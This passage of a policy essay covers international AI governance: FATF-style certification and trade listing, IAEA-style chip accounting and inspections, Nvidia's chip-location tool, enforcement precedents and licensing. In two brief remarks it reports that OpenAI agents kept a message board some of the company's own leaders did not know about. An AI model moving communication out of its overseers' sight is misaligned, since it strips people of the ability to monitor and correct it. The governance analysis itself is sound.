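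Countries that fail certification go on a list. Members can then refuse AI products whose supply chains run through a listed country, and refuse to sell that country advanced chips, cloud computing and the most capable models. According to Trager, the Netherlands could hold back the lithography machines that print chips, Germany precision optics, South Korea memory, and Japan and Taiwan the materials that chipmakers need. Trager and colleagues suggest borrowing from the export clubs that control weapons technology, which have a "no undercut" policy so that a buyer refused by one member cannot buy from another.

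In a stronger version of the proposal, a country must write the trade restrictions into its own law before the agency will certify it. Governments normally have to find the political will to punish a trading partner, and each would rather leave it to others. If the restrictions are already law, a government has to make an effort to avoid enforcing them.

### The Financial Action Task Force

This already happens in banking. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which combats money laundering and terrorist financing, began in 1989 as a short paragraph in a declaration by the G7 group of rich countries, with backing from French and American leaders. It has grown from 16 members to 40, including every major financial centre, and about 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards.

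FATF checks countries through mutual evaluations. A team of officials from other countries reads a country's laws, spends about two weeks there interviewing regulators, police and banks, and writes a report, which the members discuss and FATF publishes. The team grades the country's laws against FATF's 40 recommendations, and grades their effectiveness against 11 outcomes, such as whether the authorities investigate and prosecute money launderers.

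A country with poor grades usually gets about a year to improve. If it doesn't, FATF can put it on the grey list, which means closer monitoring and an agreed plan of repairs. The black list is for the worst cases, and FATF requires its participants to apply extra scrutiny to any transaction involving a country on it. Banks often go further than the rules demand. A bank that mishandles a risky customer can face a fine of billions of dollars and lose the relationships it needs to clear payments in dollars, so many banks simply stop doing business with blacklisted countries. Grey-listed countries pay more for finance and attract less investment. (Small banks and poor countries bear a good deal of this cost.)

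Governments do respond to being put on FATF's grey list. Türkiye, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, all signatories of the Call for Control, have each been on the list and got off it by carrying out an action plan. Trager and colleagues cite figures showing that 36 percent of countries complied with the 40 recommendations in 2012 and 76 percent did in 2022. This is good evidence that listing changes laws, but much weaker evidence that it reduces the flow of dirty money, because the figures measure the laws countries have adopted, and FATF's grades for effectiveness have generally been far lower.

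### Aviation and shipping

Two UN agencies, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Maritime Organization (IMO), also audit governments and leave the penalties to other governments.

| Body | What it audits | What it does itself | What other countries can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FATF | Laws against money laundering, and how well they work | Puts a country on the grey or black list | Make banks scrutinise its transactions |
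| ICAO | A state's oversight of its airlines, airports, aircraft and air navigation | Publishes the level of compliance and flags serious safety concerns | Bar its airlines |
| IMO | A state's compliance with shipping standards | Reports failings and recommends repairs | Detain its ships or keep them out of port |

The American aviation regulator, the FAA, independently assesses whether other countries meet ICAO's standards and can keep out the airlines of those that don't. China accepts foreign pilots' licences only if the issuing country applies at least ICAO's minimum standards. In shipping, penalties can also affect compliant countries, because their ships may face costly inspections and delays after dealing with ports in a non-compliant country.

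Trager and colleagues offer aviation as evidence that such regimes succeed. Civil aviation had 41 accidents in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, and 23 in 2019, although the number of passengers had grown many thousandfold. Jet engines, radar and better training surely contributed too, and we can't tell from these two figures how much was due to the audits. Aviation does show that rival powers, including the United States and China, can accept a common minimum standard and enforce it at their own borders.

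AI would be harder to stop at a border than a ship, because an official can see a ship's flag but can't tell by looking at a car which AI model helped design its brakes. Trager and colleagues admit that software is harder to control than physical goods and expect export controls to need further development. Certified and uncertified planks also look alike, so the Forest Stewardship Council audits every company that handles the wood. Doing the same for AI would require records throughout the supply chain of which models were used to make each product. Even so, developers in a listed country could still publish open-weight models.

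### A developer in a country that fails

A hypothetical company with forty employees trains a language model for hospitals using about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the example threshold in the 2023 report. The company has had outsiders test the model, reported its one minor incident, and obeyed every law in its country. But the national AI regulator has six employees and has never examined anybody. The agency's reviewers approve of the country's law but give the regulator a failing grade, and they put the country on the list.

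Hospitals in member countries now have to cancel their contracts. A German manufacturer that built the model into its scanners has to remove it, because the import rule covers goods that contain AI from an uncertified country. The AI company's order of chips doesn't arrive. Its American cloud provider closes its account for fear of a fine, and the company loses access to the foreign model its engineers used to write code.

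Suppose the company earned $10 million a year, $6 million of it from customers in member countries, and had costs of $9 million and savings of $5 million. Without those customers it would lose $5 million a year, so its savings would last one year. The three countries above spent about two to three years on FATF's grey list. The company would fail long before its government had hired enough inspectors, and it could do nothing by itself to shorten the wait.

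A multinational with a laboratory in the same country would have a much easier time. The 2023 report proposes that members require any AI used in developing a product to have been trained in a certified country, so the multinational could move its training runs to a subsidiary in one. The small company could also move, if it had the money, or sell itself to the multinational. If members applied only the import rule and kept selling to the listed country, the small company could drop its own model and build its product on one from a certified country. In practice, that would often mean becoming a customer of an American frontier developer. The usual reply about thresholds doesn't answer this version of the entrenchment argument, because the small company's problem is where it is located.

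Something similar has happened to airlines. In May 2021 the FAA decided that Mexico's aviation authority fell short of ICAO's standards. The FAA grades countries rather than individual airlines, so until September 2023 no Mexican airline could add flights to the United States, however good its safety record. American airlines could still add flights to Mexico.

An AI agency could soften this by examining a single company on request and exempting it. The European Union made a similar exception when it banned Kazakhstan's airlines in 2009, letting Air Astana keep its existing flights. The 2023 report proposes something close to this. The agency would monitor companies directly for governments that can't do it themselves, and the home state would still impose any penalties. Our company's government could then pass the review without building a large regulator of its own. ICAO's members helped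 Kyrgyzstan in another way after a bad audit in 2016, when experts from Georgia, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its officials.

A similar company in a certified country might even gain from the system. Today it may have to satisfy different rules in every country where it sells, and a large rival can afford more lawyers to deal with them. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical equipment, forbids countries in its certification schemes from repeating each other's tests. If an AI agency did the same, a company could sell in every member country after one set of tests. But the 2023 report's proposal would also allow groups of countries to add stricter requirements, as aviation regulators do, and each addition would reduce that saving.

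### Laws without enforcement

Under a review based only on statutes, governments would get credit for laws they don't enforce. In finance, for example, FATF gave the United States a failing grade in 2016 for the transparency of company ownership. Congress passed a law in 2021 that required companies to disclose their owners, and FATF raised the grade in 2024. In March 2025 the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the law against American companies.

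Trager and colleagues would therefore certify a country's capacity to enforce as well as its laws, and would probably judge it by outcomes, as FATF does. That is the right approach, but outcomes in AI are hard to interpret. If a regulator has punished nobody in two years, its companies may be careful or it may not be checking. Some of OpenAI's own leaders did not know about their agents' message board, and a foreign reviewer interviewing American officials would be unlikely to have found it. Data from cloud providers, which Trager proposes to use, would show who was training large models but not how the models behaved. To learn that, the agency would need information from the developers, so it would be relying on the companies whose regulation it was judging. The alternative is to send inspectors to the site, but much of this design's appeal to governments is that it avoids such inspections.

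Reviewers also can't see every rule. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey of civilian AI rules, left out defence and national security partly because governments often regulate them through unpublished documents. It explains that an outsider can't tell an unpublished rule from one that doesn't exist. National AI laws commonly exempt military systems, so a government could pass its review with an excellent civilian law while a developer did its riskiest work under a defence contract.

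### Weak standards and slow ones

If every member must accept the standards, they may end up only as strict as the least willing member will tolerate. The two most important members, the United States and China, would be reluctant. The US government fears that binding limits would hold back American firms, and Mail & Guardian notes that the Chinese government has its own strategic reasons to resist rules written elsewhere. Trager and colleagues concede that the great powers agree less about AI than they did about aviation or stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They also observe that deciding by consensus tends in practice to give powerful states more influence.

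The proposal has two levels, a global minimum and stricter standards among countries that trust each other. That could work for rules that only protect a country's own citizens. It does less to reduce the danger of a race, where the large country with the weakest rules determines how fast the others move. Still, a weak minimum could be worth having if it required prompt reporting of serious incidents, which even a reluctant government might accept.

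As an example of speed, Trager cites FATF, which adopted rules against terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. A body founded by declaration can change its standards without asking parliaments to ratify a new treaty, but parliaments still have to put the new standards into law, and that step is slow. Compliance with FATF's standards took ten years to rise from 36 to 76 percent, while a frontier AI model can become ordinary in about a year.

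A law that fixed the compute threshold at the 2023 example of 10²⁴ FLOP would by now require a licence for models far behind the frontier. A model with 30 billion parameters reaches that threshold when trained on 5.6 trillion tokens. Trager and colleagues say the threshold would have to change as methods improve. National laws could refer to a figure that the agency publishes, so that parliaments needn't vote on each update, although some constitutions would make that difficult.

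Updating the standards well also depends on information that companies and governments would rather keep secret. If a laboratory found a way to train models with a tenth of the compute, the agency ought to lower its compute threshold, but telling the agency might tip off competitors. Trager and colleagues suggest that a government could recommend a new standard without explaining why, much as states give the IAEA intelligence without revealing how they got it. They admit that other countries would find an unexplained recommendation less persuasive. A rival government might well suspect that it was meant to hold back that country's developers.

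### Listing a large country

FATF has had trouble with large countries too. It suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 over the war in Ukraine, but by late 2024 it had not agreed to Ukraine's requests to put Russia on one of its lists. The United States has never been listed, despite its failings on company ownership. FATF's power over other countries comes largely from the dollar, so it has always needed American support. An AI agency would need similar support, but the American government has said at the UN that it opposes global governance of AI.

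Trager thinks Beijing and Washington would probably join anyway, especially if their trading partners did. Whether that is right depends on how much market access the partners could withhold. In an article summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the European Union make access to their combined markets depend on safety tests and independent audits. An American developer would not want to lose those customers, so it might press its government to pass the necessary law.

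But the customers would also lose access to the developer. We can use algebra to see how much this matters. Let V be the value of a country's AI trade with the rest of the world, m the share of that trade conducted with club members, and c the cost of meeting the club's standards. Assume members cut off all AI trade with outsiders.

- If a new member may go on trading with outsiders, joining saves the trade with members and costs only the standards. It pays when mV > c.
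- If a new member must also cut off outsiders, as in the stronger version, it keeps trade worth mV and gives up trade worth (1 − m)V. Joining pays when mV − c > (1 − m)V, which means m > ½ + c/(2V).

If the standards cost a tenth of V, then in the first case the club is worth joining once it accounts for a little over 10 percent of the country's AI trade, but each member can leave the restrictions to the others, so the threat may not be carried out. In the second case the club must account for more than 55 percent. Milder restrictions don't bring that figure below half, because they weaken the threat to outsiders as much as they reduce the burden on members. This calculation leaves out the safety a country gains by joining, which would lower the share needed. Even so, a country that gets most of its AI from the United States would have little reason to join a strict club that had listed the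 United States, which has most of the world's AI computing capacity.

China would be easier to list, since American export controls already limit the chips it can buy, but its response to those controls is not encouraging. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* notes that within a year of Washington tightening the controls, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC was producing the kind of chip they were meant to block. China is still short of advanced chips, so the controls have had some effect. It also gains from following closely behind American developers, partly by training on their models' output and copying methods they have already tested. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind and would be thirteen or fourteen behind without these gains. A listing would probably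 set China back by less than that seven-month difference, because it would still benefit from published research and leaked secrets.

Many countries would also refuse to take part. McFaul argues in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* that developing countries that rely on Chinese goods and investment will not divide into rival economic blocs, particularly if China offers them cheaper AI models and nobody else has an alternative. In the algebra above, m is small for these countries.

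Trade pressure may work better as a threat made before an agreement than as a punishment after one. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any deal that keeps it in second place for good, and wants the United States to be ready to restrict trade to get a mutual one. Salib's approach relies on Washington to lead, whereas Trager's body could begin without the United States. Beijing may also have reasons to cooperate that are unrelated to trade. Lee, in *Why the U.S. and China can't hit the brakes on AI*, points to China's recent AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 and its fear that advanced AI could hack state institutions or stir up disorder. If China already wants controls at home, certification would mainly require it to let others read and grade them.

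Trager and colleagues acknowledge that, in the stronger version, the departure of a key market could lead other members to leave and reduce the agreement to the weaker version, if it survived at all. The algebra supports this, because each departure lowers m for everyone who stays.

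## Checking compliance through inspections and chip accounting

To check what a government says about its AI developers, an agency has to gather its own evidence. The IAEA has done this with nuclear material for decades, and most plans for checking compliance with an AI agreement borrow from its methods, which begin with bookkeeping.

### How the IAEA checks a country

A state starts by declaring its nuclear material. At each facility the operator counts and measures everything, and the state sends the agency an itemised list giving the type, amount, form and location of the material and any changes since the last list. The agency then does a sum:

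material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A plant that starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg should have 520 kg left. If the operator can find only 518 kg, 2 kg is unaccounted for. The gap may be innocent, because instruments are imperfect and some material sticks inside pipes. The agency estimates the largest error the instruments could plausibly produce and asks about any larger gap.

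Inspectors then visit to check the records against the material on site. They can't measure every item, so they pick some at random. If a fraction f of the items is false and inspectors check k of them, the chance of finding at least one false item is about 1 − (1 − f)^k. When 1 percent are false, 100 checks have a 63 percent chance of finding one, and 300 checks have a 95 percent chance. Between visits, cameras and numbered seals show whether anyone has moved the material. Some inspections come at short notice. States that have accepted an Additional Protocol, an extra agreement with the agency, also allow wider measures such as environmental sampling, in which inspectors collect traces that can reveal undeclared work (*The Open-Weight Paradox*, 2026).

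About once a year the agency draws a conclusion about each state by comparing what the state reported, what the inspectors found, and what the agency has learned from other sources, such as satellite images, scientific papers and other governments. To go undetected, a false declaration has to be consistent with all of this evidence.

If the agency finds a discrepancy, it asks the state to explain. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the director general takes the case to the 35-state Board of Governors, which decides whether to report a breach to the Security Council.

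### What carries over to AI

The declarations and accounts used to track uranium would work fairly well for chips, because advanced chips are expensive and manufacturers can give each one a unique identifier. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, argues that computing supply chains are much easier to monitor than nuclear ones because TSMC (the Taiwanese company that makes most leading chips) and ASML (the Dutch company whose machines print them) have no equivalents. This advantage will weaken if China succeeds in building its own chip industry.

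Nuclear inspections rely on measurements that are hard to reproduce for AI. An inspector can measure how enriched a uranium sample is, and the result means the same thing in every country. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), AI capabilities have no equivalent measurement, and judging a model may require equal expertise, whereas an inspector can count centrifuges without being as capable as the people who run them. Highly enriched uranium is also suspicious in itself, but a chip that trains a dangerous model looks the same as one that answers customers' questions. An AI inspector therefore has to find out how a chip has been used.

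In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) lists 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and looks for a counterpart to each in model development and in computing hardware. She then asks how complex each counterpart would be to build, whether it would need several governments, who would be willing to use it, and whether it could be running within a year. Many of the IAEA's tools depend on measuring nuclear material, so she looks mainly to the others for steps that governments or researchers could take soon. She takes no position on whether there should be an "IAEA for AI".

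Krawec discusses three tools in detail:

- *A database of public information* gets a high rating for feasibility. The IAEA's version gathers news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day, and software tags them by country and facility. Analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day correcting it. An AI version could add patents and chip shipments, and an independent research group could build it without anyone's consent.
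- *Voluntary reporting* gets a medium rating. States can tell the IAEA more than their agreements require, such as extra trade data. Frontier developers already publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities, risks and test results, and could add incidents and outside audits. But they can also stop.
- *Physical inventory lists* get a low rating. Developers or data-centre operators would confidentially declare their chips, memory, networking and cooling equipment to a central authority, and no authority has the power to make them do it.

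Krawec's ratings reflect how soon a tool could be used, not how much it would prove. The database scores well because building it requires no one's permission, but for the same reason it would contain only information that was already public. The inventory scores badly even though it is the closest equivalent to the accounts on which safeguards rest. Its low rating is a judgement about politics, since it requires an agency with legal powers. Her general advice to combine public information, voluntary disclosures and outside inspections is sounder than any single rating, because each source can be used to find errors in the others.

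### How many chips a training run needs

Whether inspectors would notice a training run depends largely on its size. Suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and the developer gets 40 percent of that in practice. In a day it performs

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations.

Dividing the size of a training run by this figure gives the number of chip-days the run needs. The power figures below assume 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling.

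| Training compute (FLOP) | Chip-days | Chips needed for 100 days | Power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁶ | 2.9 million | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ | 290,000 | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ | 29,000 | 290 | 0.4 megawatts |

A site drawing 40 megawatts needs a large grid connection and a great deal of cooling equipment, while one drawing 0.4 megawatts uses little more power than a large supermarket. An agency could plausibly keep track of every 40-megawatt site, but it would have great trouble finding every 0.4-megawatt one. Brundage similarly argues that the ten largest data centres in the world should be easy to follow, and the thousand largest much harder.

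The number of chips needed also falls over time. With chips four times as fast, a 10²⁶ run would take about 7,200 instead of 29,000. Better training methods reduce the number even more. Ho and colleagues cite a tenfold saving in compute every two years. At that rate, an ability that takes 29,000 chips today would take 290 in four years, even if the chips didn't improve. To keep monitoring the same ability, an agency would have to inspect smaller and smaller sites, including those of companies that nobody had in mind when the rule was written.

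Once inspectors know about a data centre, they can ask its operators how much of the site's work they can explain. A site with 10,000 chips has 3.65 million chip-days in a year. To show that they didn't carry out a 10²⁶ run, the operators must leave fewer than 2.9 million of them unexplained, which means accounting for only about 21 percent of the site's work. That share rises to 92 percent for a 10²⁵ run and over 99 percent for a 10²⁴ run. A low threshold therefore covers more sites and requires much more complete records from each.

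### The main methods and whether they exist

Researchers have proposed many ways to check compliance with an AI agreement. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten of them by whether they need the suspected country's permission or new rules for hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six "layers", three based on technology and three on people, and argues that each could eventually verify compliance by itself. That paper, mostly by researchers at the American think tank RAND, had not been formally peer reviewed when it was released.

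| Method | What it can show | How intrusive it is | Does it exist? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip registry | Who holds which chips, and roughly where | Moderately | In part, run by a chip company |
| Data-centre inspection | Whether declared chips are present and secure | Very, since foreigners enter sensitive sites | It could start at once, but no AI agreement provides for it |
| Workload checks | What the chips computed | Potentially the most, since they involve code, data and models | Mostly still research |
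| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything an insider knows | Little for equipment, more for staff | In national law and other treaties |
| National intelligence | Large hidden sites, unusual purchases, secret plans | Needs no consent | Yes |

#### Chip registries

A registry would track each chip from the factory to its owner. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, has built part of such a registry with a tool called Fleet Intelligence. Customers install a program on their servers, and Nvidia says the service gives them an inventory of their chips, health alerts and cryptographic integrity checks.

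The company can also use network delays to estimate a chip's location. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond, so if a reply comes back within one millisecond, the chip is at most about 100 km away. Other delays in the network make the estimate less precise. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not two data centres in the same city.

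On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States will have to use the tool and provide chip locations for audits by the US government, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia will also make physical checks after delivery, that it hasn't disclosed any penalties, and that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips. That is a small share of the millions of chips Nvidia has sold. Nvidia gave no starting date. A bill in the US Congress, the Chip Security Act, would make tracking a legal requirement. A House committee passed it in March, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reported, but it had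 not become law by early December.

Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argued that real-time tracking was not feasible at scale. Nvidia's tool only partly answers that objection. Hoefer also argued that a chip's location means little without context, and this objection still holds. A chip in Singapore might be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Some Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, and a registry that recorded only locations would not reveal this.

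Nvidia's announcement also complicates Krawec's low rating for hardware inventories. She assumes that only an international body with legal powers could require them, but a dominant supplier can also require them by deciding who gets chips. However, the resulting inventory belongs to an American company and serves American auditors, so China would be very unlikely to accept it as neutral evidence.

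#### Data-centre inspections

Inspectors could visit a data centre, compare its chips with the declared list and install cameras to check that none are removed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that governments could start these checks immediately, because they need access more than new technology. The IAEA's sampling method works here too. If 290 of a site's 29,000 declared chips were missing, checking 300 entries at random would reveal at least one missing chip about 95 percent of the time.

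Inspectors can easily spot an empty slot where a chip should be, but they can learn little from a visit about what the chips did last month. Wasil and colleagues expect that, to detect a forbidden training run, inspectors would need chips that keep reliable activity logs. They also propose inspecting chip factories, where the number of lithography machines limits how many chips each factory could have made.

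Rival powers have accepted visits to more sensitive places. The New START treaty allowed 18 inspections a year of American and Russian nuclear forces, with strict rules about what inspectors could count. But those visits stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and Russia later refused to resume them.

#### Workload checks

To let inspectors check what its chips have been doing, a developer would save the code, the data and regular snapshots of the model during training. An inspector would choose some segments of the training run at random, rerun them on separate computers, and see whether each snapshot led to the next. If 5 percent of the segments were false, 60 random checks would find at least one of them 95 percent of the time.

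This is difficult because repeating a computation on AI chips doesn't always give exactly the same numbers. The inspector has to allow some difference, which creates the same problem as the missing 2 kg of uranium. Both sides also need a computing cluster that neither could have tampered with, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

Inspectors could also check declared work without repeating it. Security features in the chips could produce a trustworthy record of what they ran, or an external device could monitor the data passing between them. Sensors could measure the chips' power use to show whether the declared work adds up to the expected total. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one kind of add-on security processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. In July 2025 Baker and colleagues still listed how to design suitable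 monitoring devices and analyse their data among the unsolved problems. They warn that rule-breakers will probably be able to get round the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

Another option is to limit what the hardware can do. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections within the group and very slow ones to the outside. Such a group could still send text to users but could not efficiently join thousands of other chips in a training run. Inspectors would need physical access to check the connections but would not need to see any code.

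#### Whistleblowers and intelligence services

Defectors and dissidents have exposed some of the most important violations of arms control. Defectors revealed that the Soviet Union was secretly making weapons banned by the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. Iranian dissidents exposed their country's hidden nuclear sites in 2002.

Paying informants can help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill that would offer the same share to people who report illegal chip exports and forbid employers to retaliate, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* (2026). The bill still needed approval from the House of Representatives. An international scheme would be harder to run, since a government that is breaking an agreement has many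 ways to frighten its citizens. Regular interviews with every employee might help, because talking to the inspectors would then attract no attention.

Inspectors might also learn things from interviews that they could not learn by counting chips. For example, an inspector who had talked to the OpenAI team that spotted the agents' message board in May would have learned more than one who audited the whole data centre.

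Intelligence services already look for large building projects, heat, power use and unusual purchases of equipment, and they don't need a treaty to do so. But most countries have no comparable service, so they would depend on an international agency to judge another government's secret evidence.

### Gaps in AI verification

All these methods work best on large, known sites with cooperative owners. Many advanced chips already in use lack the features that the technical methods need, so someone would have to adapt them or wait for them to wear out. Most proposals also concentrate on training. Scher and Thiergart warn that agreements may later have to cover the use of finished models and changes made to a model after its main training run, both of which are harder to monitor. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think many agreements could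 be verified but expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons.

Even perfect verification of a technical rule might not make anyone safer. Inspectors could prove that a model used less than 10²⁶ FLOP or scored below some limit on a test, but Baker and colleagues point out that somebody still has to show that the rule addresses the danger. This is partly a scientific problem, because the tests are immature. Companies and governments may also disagree about who is independent enough to run them.

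Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that verifying a comprehensive ban on AI would be almost impossible, because the technology is often secret, has both civilian and military uses, and spreads quickly to huge numbers of users. He is probably right, but counting the chips at a few dozen enormous sites is a far smaller task. The arithmetic above suggests it would be possible as long as dangerous models needed tens of thousands of chips.

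### Detecting a breach and stopping it

The IAEA's Board has twice reported Iran to the Security Council, first in 2006, after dissidents had exposed the country's hidden sites and the agency had investigated them. The Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and later imposed sanctions. The sanctions led to negotiations and the 2015 nuclear deal, under which Iran limited its programme and accepted extensive inspections. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, stresses that the United States withdrew in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Because the deal depended on American support, it then lost much of its force, even though the inspectors had not failed.

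The second attempt has gone worse. On 12 June 2025, the day before Israel's attack, the Board found that Iran was breaking its obligations, according to 24 Chasa's *За първи път от 20 години МААЕ докладва Иран на ООН*. The last estimate before the attacks put Iran's stock of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent at about 440.9 kg, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. A year later, the IAEA told its members it could give no information about the stock's size or location, according to JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting*. On 9 September 2026, the Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers action there unlikely because Russia and China, which both have vetoes, opposed the decision.

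Fifteen months passed between the Board's finding and its referral. In that time an AI developer could complete four training runs of 100 days each. The nuclear deal was designed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so other governments would have time to respond to a violation. Brundage notes that the equivalent interval for AI could conceivably be hours or even seconds, although the most dangerous activities might take months. If that interval is short, a case that must go through a board and then the Security Council will arrive too late. An agreement would need penalties that governments had settled in advance, such as an automatic halt to chip sales.

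The OPCW, which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, established that Syria had violated it and suspended some of the country's membership rights in 2021. Stronger measures needed the approval of the Security Council, where Russia protected its ally. Syria also left the IAEA's questions about its past nuclear work unanswered for years. In September 2026 Grossi, the head of the IAEA, reported "historic progress" in resolving them, according to *AIEA estima que capacidade de energia nuclear pode mais que triplicar* (2026). This progress came after rebels overthrew the Syrian government in December 2024, so the change of regime contributed at least as much as the agency's persistence.

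In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops, and it imposed sanctions. But Wasil noted that November that the OPCW had not opened an official investigation. The OPCW's rules let a member demand a "challenge inspection" of another member at 12 hours' notice, a power that many AI proposals would copy. No member is known to have used it in more than a quarter of a century, perhaps because states fear retaliation or the embarrassment of finding nothing.

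In each of these cases, a great power protected the accused, was itself the accused, or abandoned the agreement. That makes them a poor guide to how a small country would behave if the great powers agreed, but they are relevant to AI because the United States and China are the countries most likely to break an agreement in a way that matters. Inspectors would still be useful in the more hopeful version of the two-country game, where each side mainly needs proof that the other is holding back.

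### Protecting trade secrets

Workload checks are the most informative inspection method, but they are also the most dangerous for the company because they require access to the files that a rival would most like to steal. An inspector could take a copy of a model much more easily than a nuclear inspector could take a fuel rod. A model with 200 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 400 gigabytes and fits on a drive smaller than a phone.

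The simplest protection is to show inspectors less. They could count chips and check connections without seeing any code, and the agency could keep inventories confidential, as the IAEA does with states' declarations. Workload checks could run in a sealed computing cluster that both sides had inspected and that released only a short result, such as "matches the declaration". Nvidia's recent chips already offer "confidential computing", which is meant to hide data even from the machine's operator. An evaluator could use it to test a model without receiving a copy, and to confirm that the tested model was the one the company had deployed. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-funded government, which is the threat that matters between Washington and Beijing.

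Confidential summaries can also be valuable. An agency could learn from them when each company's largest run would finish, which investors and competitors would pay to know. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that verification could hinder innovation and centralise power, and they recommend restricting it to large-scale computing. They also suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action when the same device can both monitor a chip and shut it down.

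### What inspection would ask of a small developer

The forty-person company that trained a hospital model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would have used about 58,000 chip-days, or 580 chips for 100 days. It would almost certainly have rented them, so the cloud provider would handle the chip inventory and any visits to the building. If the rules required only a registry and inspections of data centres, the only effect the company noticed might be a higher rental price.

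Workload checks would demand more of the company. It would have to save its code, its data in the original order, every software version and regular snapshots of the model. It would also have to make the training run repeatable, which many developers don't bother to do, and provide an engineer to explain any mismatch. If it had trained on patients' records, privacy law might forbid it to hand them over. Staff time would cost more than the extra computing. Running 1 percent of the work again takes about 580 chip-days, which costs roughly $28,000 at $2 per chip per hour.

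Baker and colleagues' methods would not cover this company, because they are for activities that use thousands of chips for several months. Scher and Thiergart, however, think an agreement banning large training runs might have to include monitoring of even relatively small data centres, with around 5,000 chips, because a government could combine several of them. They have secret state projects in mind, but a rule written to catch those would also apply to ordinary cloud providers and, through them, to their customers.

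Limits on connections between chips could replace some of the paperwork. If the hospital company accepted a group of 128 chips with slow outside connections, nobody would need to see its code or data, but the same training run would take about 450 days instead of 100. An exemption for small developers would work better if it depended on the compute they had used and let them rent ordinary chips from a provider that kept the accounts.

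Existing verification places the heaviest demands on small companies outside the United States. Before its November announcement, Nvidia reportedly told cloud providers in Southeast Asia that they had to join its tracking system to become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to its chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The new requirement applies to neoclouds outside the United States but not to their American competitors. This has a security rationale, because smugglers have moved chips to China through Southeast Asia. But it means that a cloud provider in Malaysia now has to let its supplier monitor its equipment on behalf of a foreign government.

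## Licences, compute limits and joint laboratories

Inspectors need rules to enforce, and the strictest under discussion concern who may build advanced AI. Licensing lets any company that meets the conditions build it. A compute ceiling is stricter because nobody may train a model with more compute than it allows, however careful they are. The strictest proposal gives one international laboratory the sole right to develop advanced AI.

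### How licensing would work

In May 2023, Altman asked the US Senate for an agency that could grant and revoke licences. Jason Matheny, the chief executive of RAND, made a similar proposal to senators, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), which sets out a design for this kind of approval system. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley then proposed a framework that would make licences depend on risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. Congress did not enact it.

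*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) describes most parts of a licensing procedure. To see how they would fit together, suppose a challenger with 300 employees and $400 million wants to train a model using 10²⁶ FLOP. Renting the chips at $2 per chip per hour would cost it about $139 million.

The challenger applies for a licence before it starts training. It might have to show that it can protect the model from theft, keeps registers of risks and incidents, and has assessed the risks of the planned training run. The regulator mostly has to judge the company, because there is no model to test yet.

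The evidence improves once the model exists and can be tested. The developer tests it for dangerous capabilities, such as designing biological weapons, and for controllability, meaning whether it reliably does what its developer and users intend. Outside experts check the results. Anderljung and colleagues would count a capability as dangerous only if the model adds significantly to the harm people could do without it. That would help newcomers, because a model that only matches one already on sale adds little to that harm.

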